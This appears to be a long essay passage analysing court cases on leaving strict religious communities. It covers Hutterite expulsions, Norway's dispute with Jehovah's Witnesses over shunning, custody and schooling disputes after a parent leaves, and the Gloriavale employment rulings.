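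The stakes for the defendants seem a better explanation. Gonthier stressed how important their rights were, and a person who may lose his home and his work in one evening has a strong claim to be heard first. Oza considers a related theory, that fair procedure protects people from arbitrary power wherever it occurs. He objects that this would bring formal hearings into families and friendly clubs, where they could drive out affection and generosity. A duty that applied only when someone stood to lose a home or a living would avoid most of this problem. Anyone defending such a duty would still have to explain why so many employers can dismiss people without a hearing.

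### What a fair hearing can change

The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the colony's suit and ordered it to pay the defendants' legal costs in all three courts. Hofer and his sons had been members all along, and the three younger men kept their right to live at the colony. But the Court left open the colony's claim to property the group had accumulated during the dispute. Justice Gonthier thought the colony's articles might entitle it to that property even while the men remained members.

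The seven were still living on the colony when the court ruled, about five years after the quarrel began. Lawsuits are expensive, but the delay was valuable to people who had no savings and would otherwise have had to find a house and a job at once.

Notice can also expose bad faith. Suppose a colony's leaders want to expel a man because he has embarrassed a powerful elder. If they must put their reasons in writing, they will probably cite disobedience. He can then ask which order he disobeyed, and show that others ignored the same order without punishment. The voters may not care, but a court can set aside an expulsion made in bad faith, and he would have some evidence of it.

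A colony acting in good faith can start the expulsion again. It could send Hofer a letter accusing him of disobedience, wait two weeks, listen to him and vote him out. Gonthier admitted that a hearing might not change anything. The clearest example is the converts at Interlake, who left with nothing even though the majority in *Hofer v. Hofer* found that their colony had followed its rules and observed natural justice.

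Procedural rules also protect a faction better than a lone member. Lakeside's articles required four-fifths of the male members to attend before a meeting could decide anything. In a colony with 20 baptised men, that means 16. If one man stays away from the meeting on his expulsion, the other 19 can go ahead. If four allies stay away with him, only 15 remain and the meeting cannot act, assuming the accused still count as members. Women had no vote, even when their homes depended on the result.

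The dispute at Lakeside continued after the ruling. Esau (2007), in *The Courts and the Colonies*, traces about a dozen lawsuits in Canada and the United States to the attempt to remove Hofer's group, and devotes part of the book to a second round of litigation at Lakeside. By then Manitoba's colonies were splitting over Kleinsasser's leadership. The 1992 judgment set out how a colony should hold a fair meeting, but it was of little use when two groups each claimed to be the colony and disagreed about who could call a meeting.

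## Norway and the Jehovah's Witnesses: shunning as a barrier to leaving

The Canadian courts would not hear Randy Wall's complaint about his expulsion because his congregation had never promised him a home or a living. In Norway, the government itself objected to Jehovah's Witnesses shunning people who leave, because it thought the practice pressured members to stay and harmed children. In 2022 it refused the Witnesses their yearly state grant and withdrew their registration as a religious community, but it did not forbid shunning. The Witnesses sued and lost in the Oslo District Court in 2024, but won in the Court of Appeal in 2025 and in the Supreme Court on 29 April 2026. The Supreme Court judges split three to two over whether shunning violates the right to leave.

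### What registration brings

Norway's grants to minority religions grew out of its state church. An 1845 law let other Christian communities form and exempted their members from taxes that funded the state church. In 1969, a grant to each community replaced the exemption. The Constitution now requires the state to support all religious and belief communities on equal terms, as the Supreme Court explained in its judgment on the Witnesses, Høyesterett (2026).

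Under the Religious Communities Act of 2020, a registered community can claim a grant for each member, roughly equal to what national and local government give the Church of Norway per member. Registration also lets it conduct legally valid weddings and gives stronger legal protection to what people tell its ministers in confidence. The Witnesses put their grants at NOK 16–18 million a year, or about NOK 1,300 for each of the 12,727 members they claimed for in 2021. An unregistered community can still own property, worship and preach.

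The Act requires that members always be able to leave by giving written notice. Officials can refuse a grant if a community uses violence or coercion, makes threats, violates children's rights, breaks discrimination law or "otherwise seriously" violates other people's rights and freedoms. They can also refuse one if the community encourages such violations. Officials can withdraw registration on the same grounds, but the threshold is higher.

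The Act does not mention shunning. In 2013 a government-appointed committee considered a rule against funding communities whose treatment of former members led to complete ostracism or serious financial consequences. It thought such a rule would be justified but too hard to define. The judges therefore had to decide whether shunning fell under the Act's general wording.

### The six decisions

The Witnesses applied for their 2021 grant in February of that year. Soon afterwards Rolf Furuli, a former member, wrote to the Ministry of Children and Families that the community had given an incomplete account of shunning. He wrote that a grandfather who kept visiting an expelled grandchild would face expulsion himself. The ministry passed the letter to the county governor, the state's regional office for Oslo and Viken.

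On 27 January 2022 the county governor refused the grant, finding that the Witnesses obstructed members' right to leave and violated children's rights. The ministry upheld the refusal in September on the basis of children's rights alone, saying it did not need to decide whether the Witnesses had obstructed the right to leave.

The county governor then asked the Witnesses whether they would change their practice, and they answered that they would not change their beliefs or practices in Norway. On 22 December 2022 the office withdrew their registration and refused a new one because it concluded that the violations would continue (Statsforvalteren i Oslo og Viken, *Vedtak om tap av registrering*, 2022). Human Rights Without Frontiers, a group that supports the Witnesses, says in its statement *NORWAY* that a court suspended this decision eight days later but lifted the suspension in April 2023.

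The county governor then refused the 2022 grant because the Witnesses had changed nothing, and the grants for 2023 to 2025 because the Witnesses were no longer registered. In total, there were five decisions on grants and one on registration. Of the 724 communities that registered under the new Act in 2021, only the Witnesses have lost their registration or been denied a grant.

### What happens to adults who leave

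The Witnesses' handbooks tell members to stop keeping company with anyone who has left or been expelled. One says that "our loyalty to Jehovah must be stronger than our loyalty to anyone else". The rule has two main exceptions for relatives. Those who share a home continue their ordinary family life, apart from worship, and those who live elsewhere may have contact over necessary family matters, such as illness.

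A member who ignores these rules may face discipline. If he repeatedly sees a former member who is not a relative, three elders may form a judicial committee, which can expel him. If the former member is a relative, the elders first advise the current member and may take away his privileges in the congregation. They form a committee only if the two keep worshipping together or he keeps openly criticising the expulsion. A board member of the Norwegian branch testified that he knew of nobody expelled for too much contact.

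Jehovah's Witnesses treat members who stop attending differently from those who formally leave. Suppose a woman lives with her husband and has a grown daughter and a mother in the same congregation. If she stops going to meetings, all three can keep seeing her as before. If she sends a letter saying she has left, her husband can still live with her normally, but her daughter and mother are expected to avoid her unless there is a family need. The shunning is therefore a response to formal resignation, the act that the law protects. The Witnesses can fairly point out that she may stop practising without losing anyone, but she would then have to remain a member of a religion she may no longer believe in.

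It is uncertain how many members stay to avoid being shunned. The county governor received letters from members who said they wanted to leave but stayed to keep their families and friends. The Borgarting Court of Appeal (2025) accepted that some members do this. The Supreme Court majority was less persuaded, because the state had produced no systematic study and most of the people who testified about bad effects had left anyway.

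The former members who testified could describe what they had lost by leaving, but not how many others had been deterred from doing so. A member who stays to keep contact with her daughter has good reason not to say so in court. The state could have commissioned an anonymous survey of members, which would have had its own flaws but would have reached some of the people whose freedom to leave was in dispute.

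### Baptised minors

Jehovah's Witnesses do not baptise infants. Most children who join do so between 15 and 18, although the Court of Appeal heard evidence of baptisms at 11 and 13. Norwegian law lets people choose their religion from the age of 15.

A baptised minor who commits what the elders consider a serious sin, such as having sex outside marriage, may have to explain it to them with her parents present. If she does not repent, they can expel her. She can still live at home, and her parents remain responsible for her care and may still study the Bible with her. But she loses her friends in the congregation and most contact with believing grandparents, or with siblings who have moved out.

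The Oslo District Court ruled for the state on 4 March 2024, holding that shunning violated children's rights, including their right to leave. Massimo Introvigne, a critic of the ruling, described it as covering adults too, but Norway's Supreme Court (Høyesterett) noted that the lower court had left that question open.

*Jehovah's Witnesses ease shunning rules after blow in Oslo court* (van Vlastuin, 2024) reports that the Witnesses eased their discipline of minors worldwide within two weeks of the ruling. Two elders now meet the child and her parents first, and can take no further action if the child has a good attitude and is responding to her parents' guidance. The timing suggests the litigation had some influence, though the community had told Norway it would not change. The revised rules still allow elders to expel a minor who continues the misconduct without repenting.

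The Court of Appeal overturned the District Court's ruling in March 2025. It concluded, "with doubt", that neither the elders' questioning nor the shunning amounted to psychological violence against children. A girl might have to describe her sexual conduct to adult men with little training in child welfare, while her parents were under instructions not to shield her from discipline. The judges accepted that this could be humiliating, but thought it too brief to amount to violence, which normally involves a repeated or lasting pattern. They thought the shunning did not isolate a child enough to amount to violence, because the child still had life at home and friends outside the community.

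The state also alleged negative social control, meaning systematic supervision, pressure, threats or coercion to make someone follow a group's norms. Norway has no general statutory ban on it. The legislature's explanatory papers listed it beside forced marriage and genital mutilation, so the judges required serious conduct. They agreed that fear of expulsion could strongly affect a teenager's behaviour, but found that the state had not shown how far baptised minors felt such pressure.

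The court also relied on the child's religious freedom, reasoning that if a 15-year-old is mature enough to join, she must be free to accept the known consequences. But the same judges thought a 15-year-old was unlikely to understand those consequences fully, and an 11-year-old even less likely, which weakens their argument. A legal system can let a girl join at 15 without treating her baptism as consent to lose her grandparents if she changes her mind at 17. The Amish join later, so they can more plausibly claim that members knew what they were promising.

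All five Supreme Court judges agreed that the state had not proved psychological violence or negative social control. The evidence included only one recent expulsion of a minor, a 17-year-old, and the court knew nothing more about the case. The majority said its view could change if the state showed that the Witnesses expelled minors on some scale. That is a reasonable requirement for proving harm from expulsion, but it is less suited to the complaint that the threat of expulsion makes children obey, because if the threat always worked, no children would be expelled.

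### When pressure to stay becomes undue

The European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to change religion, but the European Court of Human Rights has never ruled on whether shunning violates that freedom. All five Norwegian Supreme Court judges borrowed a test from the European Court's cases about winning converts and asked whether shunning puts undue pressure on members to stay in the religion. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court found nothing improper in a Jehovah's Witness going door to door to persuade people. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), it found that military officers had put improper pressure on their subordinates.

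Justice Therese Steen, writing for the majority, conceded that shunning could put clear psychological pressure on members not to leave. But the pressure was indirect, because nobody threatened or coerced members who were thinking of leaving. It came from a religious teaching that members knew about when they joined. People who left could still see relatives and friends outside the religion. Witness children attend ordinary schools, adults have ordinary jobs, and the community's members, about 12,000 in total, are spread across the country and do not dominate any neighbourhood. Former Witnesses therefore keep their homes and livelihoods, unlike former Hutterites.

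Steen thought there had to be proof that shunning actually deterred people from leaving, not just that it could. She found support in Germany, where the Constitutional Court had held in 2000 that officials could not rely on the Witnesses' teachings alone and had to examine the real consequences. After inquiries across the country, a Berlin court ruled for the Witnesses in 2005 because nobody had proved that members were unable to leave.

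Justice Thomas Poulsen, joined by Justice Aage Thor Falkanger, disagreed about both the evidence and the pressure. He thought the state could act on a real and immediate risk to the right to leave, without proving that fear had kept particular members from leaving. He also relied on the Act's wording, under which a community can lose its grant for encouraging a violation. That wording makes the Witnesses answerable for what their handbooks recommend, but it does not settle whether the recommended conduct is a violation.

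Poulsen's account of the pressure is more persuasive. People who leave any close-knit religion often lose touch with relatives, and he accepted that this alone would not be the community's fault. But this community instructed members to break off contact and could discipline those who refused. It also states in its own literature that losing family and friends may bring a person back, so the loss is partly intended as pressure.

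He did not think it mattered much that members know about shunning when they join. Religious people often give up freedoms that the state would otherwise protect, and he thought this made it more important that they could regain them by leaving. Steen's point about advance knowledge has some force for a person baptised at 40, but much less for one baptised at 15 whose whole family already belonged.

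Poulsen agreed that the state had not proved psychological violence against children, but he found that shunning violated a child's right to leave. The two findings are compatible because pressure can be wrong without being violent. A 16-year-old who leaves remains part of the household but loses the religious life that fills much of the family's free time, and once she moves out, she may lose most contact with her parents. Poulsen thought this was plainly undue pressure. He reached the same conclusion about adults only after considerable doubt.

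### Whether the state was interfering with private friendships

The Norwegian state argues that the Jehovah's Witnesses use a member's family to keep her from leaving, and that a right to leave is worth little if she would lose her mother and her children by using it. The courts that heard the case on appeal did not deny that a member who leaves could lose her family in this way.

The Witnesses answered that people are free to choose their company, and that a grandmother who avoids her grandson for religious reasons is exercising her own freedom. Steen agreed. She thought that making registration depend on contact with former members would indirectly pressure current members to resume that contact. She cited a case in which the European Court rejected parents' complaint that their adult children had joined a monastic order that forbade contact with them. The court treated relations between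 adult relatives as a private matter.

Poulsen replied that the question was how far the community could push its members to stay apart, and that nobody was asking the state to order people to meet. If the Witnesses dropped the rule and told members to decide for themselves, some mothers would still refuse to see a daughter who had left, and the state would have no complaint against the community. Other mothers would call their daughters right away. Only these mothers had been staying away because of the rule, and dropping it would not force the others to make contact.

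This addresses the claim about forced association, but not the one about belief. The Witnesses think the Bible requires shunning, so a community that dropped the rule to keep its grant would be changing its teaching for money. After their first defeat, Jehovah's Witnesses (2024) complained that the state would deny them recognition unless they changed how they removed unrepentant wrongdoers. They also argued in court that contact with former members was already a matter of individual conscience. The Court of Appeal could not find that freedom in their texts. If members do have it, the community could say so in its handbooks without giving up much.

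### Refusing a grant and banning a practice

Norway responded to shunning by withholding money and legal privileges from the Jehovah's Witnesses, which left them free to go on shunning. It could instead have penalised people who refuse to speak to a former member, which would have been an extreme intrusion into private life. It could also have forbidden elders to discipline members who keep in touch with former members, which would have restricted the community's control over its own membership.

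The litigation concerned only the third. The Supreme Court decided that the Act's conditions for refusing the grants and registration were not met. It did not rule on a ban, because nobody had proposed one. Shunning would still have been legal if Poulsen's view had prevailed. In a separate case in 2022, the court was willing to review a Witness's expulsion because of its effect on her welfare, but it let the expulsion stand (Supreme Court of Norway, *Decision on exclusion from Jehovah's Witnesses is not set aside*, 2022).

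Opinions differ on how much it should matter that a state refused a grant rather than imposing a ban. Poulsen thought the state needed less justification for a measure that left the Witnesses free to meet, preach and own property. The Convention does not oblige a country to fund religions. He dismissed the foreign rulings partly because none seemed to concern such a limited measure. The German case is closer than he allowed, because it also concerned a privileged legal status rather than a ban.

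But a refusal can still penalise a belief when nearly everyone else receives the money. Witnesses pay taxes that support the Church of Norway and hundreds of other communities, and the grants began as a replacement for an exemption from such taxes. Going without a grant therefore singles the Witnesses out in Norway, as it would not in a country that funded no religion. Both groups of judges accepted that refusing registration interferes with religious freedom when registration brings special benefits, though Steen was unsure whether withholding a grant alone would do so. Poulsen thought the interference was justified.

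There is also a practical argument against such conditions. When the government proposed the Act, it warned that intrusive terms could lead small communities to give up their grants and look for money elsewhere, and that the state would then lose contact with them. Losing that contact would not help a teenager who wanted to leave.

All five judges struck down the refusal of the 2021 grant, while the other five decisions were struck down by the majority alone. The ministry had based the 2021 refusal only on children's rights, so Poulsen thought the judges could not uphold it by relying on the right to leave. The Act says officials "may" refuse a grant, and a court cannot assume they would have refused one for a reason they chose not to consider.

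The legislature could still write a specific condition about shunning, but the rule the committee considered in 2013 might not have covered the Jehovah's Witnesses, because the Borgarting Court of Appeal found that people who leave them do not face complete ostracism or serious financial loss. A rule broad enough to cover them would have to specify how much family contact a former member may lose before the community loses its grant.

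## When one parent leaves: courts choosing a child's school and home

Young children, unlike adult relatives of former Jehovah's Witnesses, cannot decide for themselves whether to stay in touch with someone who leaves. When one parent leaves a religious community and the other stays, a family court may have to decide where the children live and which school they attend. In *Re G* (2012), English judges let a mother who had left a strictly Orthodox Jewish community move her five children to a less strict school. In *Weisberger v. Weisberger* (2017), New York judges let a mother who had stopped living as a Hasidic Jew keep her three children living with her, but left them in Hasidic schools.

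### What the welfare test asks

In *Yoder* the state wanted to overrule parents who agreed with each other, so it had to justify doing so. In a custody dispute the parents disagree, and one of them has asked a judge to decide. Both have religious freedom, so the judge cannot choose between them by deferring to parents' beliefs.

The Children Act 1989 makes the child's welfare the "paramount consideration" in English law. New York judges similarly ask what is in the child's best interests. They look at each parent's care and guidance, the quality of each home and how an order would affect the child's relationship with the other parent. Neither test requires a parent to show that a decision would burden his or her religion. Judges consider a parent's religious wishes but follow them only as far as doing so is good for the child.

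English judges once settled these disputes by deferring to the father. In 1883 they let a father impose what a later judge called "much unnecessary hardship" on his 17-year-old daughter in the name of his faith. Suesspicious Minds' *Ultra Orthodox or Orthodox*, a lawyer's blog post that reproduces much of *Re G*, describes the case. Parliament put mothers and fathers on an equal footing in 1925.

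Judges could also treat a change of religion as harmful in itself. The Court of Appeal's *In the matter of M (Children)* (2017) describes a 1902 case in which a woman became a Catholic while guardian of her Protestant niece. The judge removed her as guardian, partly because seeing her worship in a different church might disturb the girl's peace of mind.

By 1975 the attitude had changed. Lord Justice Scarman, deciding between a Jehovah's Witness mother and a father in the Church of England, warned against exaggerating the dangers of an unpopular sect. Most people liked birthday parties and games on Saturdays, he wrote, but growing up without them was not necessarily bad for children.

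The welfare test gives a judge far more power over schooling than the compelling interest test does, but only once a family is in court. Suppose two neighbouring couples send their daughters to the same strictly Orthodox school. One couple separates, and the mother asks a judge to move her daughter. The judge can do so just because another school would be better for the girl. The other couple's daughter might benefit just as much from moving, but nobody will ask a judge to move her. *In the name of God* (Eskerie, 2012) points out that officials would have to clear a legal threshold before they could intervene in that family.

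### Re G: two kinds of Jewish school

The parents in *Re G* came from families that had belonged to the Charedi, or strictly Orthodox, community for generations, according to *Re G (Children) 2012*, a summary by the barristers' chambers 4PB. They separated in October 2010. The mother left the community but still considered herself an Orthodox Jew.

The father wanted the children, aged 3 to 11, to attend single-sex Charedi schools. The mother preferred a co-educational "Modern Orthodox" education. Law & Religion UK's *Manifestation of belief and religious upbringing* (2012) mentions that most pupils at the kind of school she preferred had a television at home. The parents therefore disagreed about how the children would live as well as what they would learn, though neither wanted a secular school.

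Judge Copley, who heard the case first, had evidence that boys at the schools the father preferred rarely gained secular qualifications beyond GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at about 16, and that girls did so even more rarely. There was also evidence that a less strict life would harm the children's relationships with their grandparents and other relatives, while a strict one would harm their relationship with their mother. Cafcass, the service that advises English family courts about children, concluded in a report that the mother's choice was better on balance, and the judge agreed.

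The father appealed, arguing that Copley had given too much weight to secular education and too little to a whole way of life. The appeal judges dismissed his case in October 2012. Lord Justice Munby wrote that a judge must act as a "judicial reasonable parent", using the standards of 2012. Such a parent treats equality of opportunity, including between boys and girls, as a basic value and encourages children to have aspirations. The parent also tries to raise children who, as adults, can decide what kind of life to lead and, as far as practicable, lead it. Munby therefore thought judges should be cautious about any upbringing that might close off those decisions.

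This is close to Feinberg's argument for an open future, but Munby only needed a reason to choose between two schools, as the parents had asked the court to do. He didn't have to show that every child has a right to such an education.

There was also evidence that the children would find it easier to become stricter later than to leave a strict community they had grown up in. If that is right, the mother's school was the safer choice, because the children could still reverse it. The claim is plausible, since a strict community has good reason to welcome people who want to join and may shun those who leave. But a boy who returned to the Charedi community at 20 could not recover ten years of lost closeness with his grandparents, and he might no longer want the life his father had hoped to give him.

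The father's case for continuity was also weakened by the time the children had spent with their less observant mother since the separation. No school could restore the exclusively Charedi childhood he wanted for them, though Munby accepted that the strict schools would still have kept them much more within that way of life.

In *Re G*, the appeal judges asked whether Copley had been plainly wrong, a test that left him considerable room for judgment. The ruling therefore doesn't require courts to choose the less strict school in every case, though the judges said they would probably have reached the same decision themselves.

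### Weisberger: the upbringing agreement

Naftali and Chava Weisberger were both 19 when a matchmaker introduced them, according to *Weisberger v Weisberger* (2017), a ruling by New York's Appellate Division, Second Department. Their families had helped found a branch of Hasidic Judaism, a strictly Orthodox movement. The couple married in 2002 and had two daughters and a son. In 2005 Chava told Naftali that she was attracted to women.

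In 2008 Chava and her husband signed a divorce settlement under which the children would live mainly with her. Both parents promised a "Hasidic upbringing in all details, in home or outside of home", and the father would choose the schools. Chava testified that she had never spoken to a lawyer. A rabbi was supposed to add her changes to the agreement, but they were missing when she came to sign. The rabbi said he would take care of it, and she signed.

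By late 2012 she had come out publicly as a lesbian, dressed the children in secular clothes, cut her son's sidelocks and let a friend, a transgender man, move into the home. The father asked for sole custody. He testified that her sexuality was not his motive but that he had expected her to keep it secret from the children. He wanted her to have only an hour or two of supervised visits a week, and when asked about a compromise he said there was "no place for compromising in our religion".

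The mother asked to change the agreement. She proposed a progressive Orthodox school that accepted gay people, and offered to keep a kosher home and let the father have the children on Jewish holidays.

The trial judge gave the father sole custody, saying the agreement made the children's religious upbringing a "paramount factor." The mother could have the children without supervision from Monday afternoon to Thursday morning, but only if she fully observed Hasidic practice whenever they were with her and whenever she appeared at their schools. If she stopped, she could see them only on supervised, therapeutic visits.

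### What the New York court changed

In August 2017 the appeals judges left the children living mainly with their mother. They held that religion is one factor in a custody decision and cannot decide it alone, and that parents cannot bind a court to an arrangement that is bad for their children. The mother had looked after the children since birth, while the father had failed to use all his visiting time or meet his basic financial obligations. He hadn't let the children into his house for the first 18 months of his new marriage. He had no doubts about the mother's ability to care for them, apart from the views she exposed them to.

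The judges then rejected the order that she practise Hasidic Judaism. The parents had agreed to give the children a Hasidic upbringing, but the agreement didn't require her to follow any religion, dress in a particular way or hide her identity. Even a clear promise to do so would not have justified the order, because the Constitution forbids the government to coerce anyone into religious practice. The judges called it "wholly inappropriate" to use supervised visits to make her behave religiously.

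The second reason matters most for other parents, because a careful lawyer could write an agreement that also covered the parent's conduct. In *Cohen v Cohen* (2020), the Appellate Division, Second Department, applied the rule to a father. The trial judge had referred to the "cultural norms" of the children's upbringing, which, according to New York Appellate Digest (2020), meant that each parent had to obey Hasidic religious rules. The appeals court struck down the requirement that the father himself obey them.

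The distinction between a parent's religion and a child's is harder to maintain at home. Chava had to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the children's clothes and behaviour met Hasidic standards while they were with their father or at school. She also had to keep a kosher home and feed the children only kosher food in a way consistent with Hasidic practice. The kosher requirement is easier to defend because she had offered to keep kosher. She could also follow the rules without believing in them, and she remained free to tell her children what she believed. But the requirement still made her live partly by a religion she had left, because it controlled what food she could keep in her own kitchen.

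She also lost on schooling. The judges let the father keep the final say over education because the children had spent their whole lives in the Hasidic community, and their schools and extended families belonged to it. The judges gave "great weight" to keeping things as they were. Unlike the English judges, they did not discuss what qualifications the pupils gained or how well the schools prepared them to choose another life.

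The agreement helps explain the difference, since it had given the father control of schooling, while the mother in *Re G* was not bound by a comparable promise. But the New York judges said such clauses bind only as far as they serve the child, so the agreement alone could not justify leaving the children where they were. Continuity could justify it, though a court that considered the children's futures as well as their present ties would also have looked at what the schools taught. The children had their own lawyer, but the opinion doesn't record what they wanted.

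### When leaving costs a parent the children

If courts always favored continuity in a child's upbringing, the parent who left the community would always lose. A believer with a five-year-old would have to hide her doubts for 13 years to be certain of keeping the child until adulthood. A state can reasonably decline to intervene when friends stop speaking to someone who leaves, but it is responsible when its own court orders the loss of custody.

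Continuity is still valuable for children, but the community can make a change more harmful by punishing the family for it. The Court of Appeal faced this problem in the Manchester case it decided in December 2017, four months after *Weisberger*.

A transgender woman, whom the judgments call the father, left her Charedi family in 2015 to live as a woman and wanted to see her five children. Both parents wanted the children to stay in the community, so schooling was not in dispute.

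The trial judge, Mr Justice Peter Jackson, listed 15 arguments for letting the father and children meet and found that losing the relationship would seriously harm the children. But he also thought the community would probably reject the children and their mother if they saw the father, and that this would be worse. A foster carer had described taking in a 15-year-old girl because of sexual abuse within the community, after which the girl lost all her childhood friends. The children's guardian and outside experts also advised against face-to-face contact, though they found the decision very close. Jackson allowed only indirect contact, such as letters, four times a year.

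The appeal judges overturned this decision. They objected that courts would feel less able to act the more adults confined a child to a narrow way of life and the less willing they were to compromise. When one parent turns a child against the other in an ordinary dispute, judges may threaten to move the child to the other parent's home. The Court of Appeal thought Jackson should have warned the mother and the community that he might take similarly drastic steps, even placing the children in public care. It also thought he had given up on contact without trying it once.

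The judges were right that if a threat to ostracise children keeps a parent away, the next community has a reason to make the same threat. But Jackson's problem was harder than usual because the pressure came partly from neighbours who were not parties to the case. A mother who obeys an order to let her children see their father still cannot make other parents let their children play with hers. The threat of public care would also work only if people believed a judge would carry it out, which would take the children from both their mother and the community.

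The case went back for a new hearing. The summary of *A (Children) (Contact)* (2020) records that in January 2020, more than four years after she left home, the father very reluctantly accepted that the children opposed contact and dropped her claim. English judges consider the wishes of children old enough to express sensible views, and forced visits with a reluctant teenager are unlikely to go well. Yet these children, like Frieda Yoder, had strong reasons to give the answer their community wanted.

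### Whether judges rank ways of life

A rule that favours opportunity has the opposite fault, because the parent who stays in a strict community will usually lose. Eskerie agrees with the result in *Re G* but thinks the more liberal school will very likely win other cases too. He suspects he agrees partly because he shares the majority's values. A devout Jewish parent, like an Amish one, may not see the chance to leave the faith as a benefit.

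Munby's three aims favour some ways of life over others, although he said that courts do not weigh one religion against another and he did not call either parent's beliefs false. He also described the reasonable person whose standards he was applying as "receptive to change" and "broadminded", which puts a parent who values unchanging tradition at a disadvantage.

Still, a judge choosing a school has to use some standard. Qualifications are useful in many ways of life, as are the reading and arithmetic that the Amish teach. The preference for a less strict school is harder to defend if the strict one also teaches well, because the judge is then choosing mainly between two kinds of religious life.

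Courts could try to avoid the ranking by enforcing whatever the parents had agreed, which many people would find fair. But communities could then ask every couple to sign a strict upbringing clause at marriage, and a parent who later lost their faith would already have given up their say in how the children were raised. A parent might also have signed an agreement without a lawyer, as Chava Weisberger did.

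Alternatively, courts could let the parent who has done most of the caring choose the school, so that judges would not have to compare schools. In *Weisberger* this would have favoured the mother. But the decision about who is the main carer would then matter more, and each parent would have a reason to argue in that dispute that the other's way of life is bad for the children.

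## Former members' claims over schooling and unpaid work

Chava Weisberger asked a court to move her children to another school while they were young enough to benefit. Other people who left strict communities have gone to court over their own upbringing. In New Zealand, nine former members of Gloriavale, a Christian commune, won rulings in 2022 and 2023 that they had been employees there, three of them from the age of six. In Quebec, Yohanan Lowen and his wife, Clara Wasserstein, asked a judge to declare that the province had failed to secure an education for children in the Hasidic community they had left, but they lost in 2020. Judges in both countries heard from former members, a group almost absent from the trial in *Yoder*.

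### Work at Gloriavale

Gloriavale is on an isolated site on the West Coast of the South Island and has about 600 members, most of them under 18. Members own nothing individually, as in a Hutterite colony. Co-founder Hopeful Christian wrote most of the first version of Gloriavale's rulebook, *What We Believe*, for a trip to Hutterite communities in the United States, according to Chief Judge Christina Inglis's *Pilgrim v Attorney General* (2023). One man, the Overseeing Shepherd, has the final say over both religion and work.

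Hosea Courage, Daniel Pilgrim and Levi Courage were born in the community and left before they became full members. In *Hosea Courage, Daniel Pilgrim and Levi Courage v The Attorney-General* (2022), Inglis broadly accepted their evidence about life there. Their work went by three different names as they grew up, but she found that little changed except the hours.

| Age | Gloriavale's name for the work | What the boys did |
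|---|---|---|
| 6 to 14 | Chores | Worked in gardens, a moss factory and dairy farms, before and after school |
| 15 | Transition year | Worked full-time, mainly in the honey and pet food businesses, for up to 70 hours a week and sometimes more |
| 16 and over | Associate partnership | Continued full-time; one averaged 60 to 70 hours a week in a hunting business, plus early milkings |

Six to 12 people worked in the moss factory at a time. Only two were adults, and the children did the same job, picking sticks out of moss on a conveyor belt. From the age of 13, Daniel milked cows two or three mornings a week, typically from 4 a.m. to 7 a.m. Supervisors hit boys who worked too slowly, and children sometimes missed meals as a punishment.

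New Zealand generally requires children to stay at school until they are 16, so the year at 15 was officially work experience. A Gloriavale teacher said that the national qualifications authority had agreed to the programme and that government school inspectors had assessed it positively. But none of the three boys appears to have earned any credit towards a qualification, and they described the year as the end of their schooling. The teacher, who was also one of the community's leaders, admitted that the leaders had wanted children to leave school at 15 and had used the programme to do this.

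At 16 the boys signed a document that made them associate partners. The partnership paid money into bank accounts in their names and moved it straight to a shared account. At $17 an hour, one of the labour rates mentioned in evidence, a 60-hour week would be worth $1,020. The community spent about $26 a week on each person's food. Housing, clothes and medical care cost more, but Inglis thought it reasonable to assume that the boys' work was worth far more than their keep.

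The six women in the second case worked on the Teams, groups that cooked, cleaned and did the laundry for the whole community. Most started helping between the ages of five and eight, and they began working full-time when they left school at about 14 to 16. In a typical week in 2018, the women and girls made more than 11,000 meals and washed at least 17,000 items. Virginia Courage, Hosea's mother, worked on the Teams for 20 years. Inglis left disputes about the women's exact hours for a later stage but had no doubt that they had worked extremely hard.

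### What makes someone an employee

Under New Zealand's Employment Relations Act, an employee is a person of any age who works "for hire or reward under a contract of service". A judge must decide the real nature of the relationship and cannot treat the parties' description of it as decisive. The Act excludes volunteers from this definition only if they neither expect nor receive a reward.

Gloriavale's leaders argued that nobody had intended to make a contract and that the younger boys had done chores, like children in any family. The government's lawyer and an independent lawyer appointed to assist the court also thought the boys had not been employees before they were 15. Inglis disagreed, finding that the leaders had decided where and how long the boys worked based on what the businesses needed, and that the businesses had profited from the work, which was often dangerous.

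She treated the women's work in much the same way. Someone who cooks dinner for her family at home is not an employee, but the Teams fed hundreds of people from a commercial kitchen, on a roster the women could not refuse. The Overseeing Shepherd accepted that such work would normally be paid elsewhere.

Inglis's most contestable finding was that the members worked for a reward. No one had promised them wages, so she counted food, shelter and permission to stay with their families, because members who refused to work risked losing these. A convent might also send away a nun who refused every duty, and few people would call the nun its employee. Inglis answered that Gloriavale tied support to work unusually strictly. Its rulebook said that people who did not work hard should get nothing to eat. She contrasted Gloriavale with the Israelite House of David, a commune in Michigan where members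 chose their own jobs and could not be expelled.

That distinction would make a Hutterite colony a borderline case, since its members promise their labour and the colony supports them only while they obey its rules. The leaders cited a 1994 case about Hutterites, but Inglis gave it little weight because the South Dakota court had dealt with employment status in a single paragraph.

### Consent by people raised in the group

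Gloriavale's lawyer said the boys' parents had chosen this life for them and that a court should be wary of intruding on parents' decisions. He argued that as the boys matured, they could decide for themselves whether to stay or leave, which he called the "stark choice".

The first part of this argument resembles the one that succeeded in *Yoder*, but the evidence did not support it. Parents could ask for a different placement, and the leaders sometimes agreed, but the parents did not make the decision. Zion Pilgrim, Daniel's father and a former leader, said of parents' authority, "You sign it away before you get married."

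Members were legally free to leave, but leaving was very hard. A teenager who left would have no money and little knowledge of the outside world, and would probably lose contact with relatives who stayed. Many had also been taught that people who left would go to hell. According to the leaders' own figures, 17 boys but only four girls had left between the ages of 15 and 17. The Overseeing Shepherd, Howard Temple, acknowledged that young women faced particular obstacles to leaving, though girls might also have been more content.

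The court appointed an expert, Dr Norris, to give evidence on whether women in such a community choose their role. She thought people who join as adults chose deliberately, because they have known other ways of life. It is much harder to tell whether someone born there has chosen. A woman who says she is happy may mean it, and an outsider has no obvious basis for contradicting her, but she may never have considered doing anything else. One current member, asked whether she had felt able to turn down a task, said she had never really thought about it. Inglis concluded that the six women had little or no real choice about their work.

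She also had an argument that did not depend on that finding. Most employees choose their jobs, and New Zealand law does not let workers sign away their basic rights, so a person who gladly accepts half the minimum wage is still entitled to all of it. Inglis could therefore have accepted that the members worked willingly and still called them employees. This is a better basis for the ruling because a judge who relies on it does not have to decide whether a believer's wishes are really her own.

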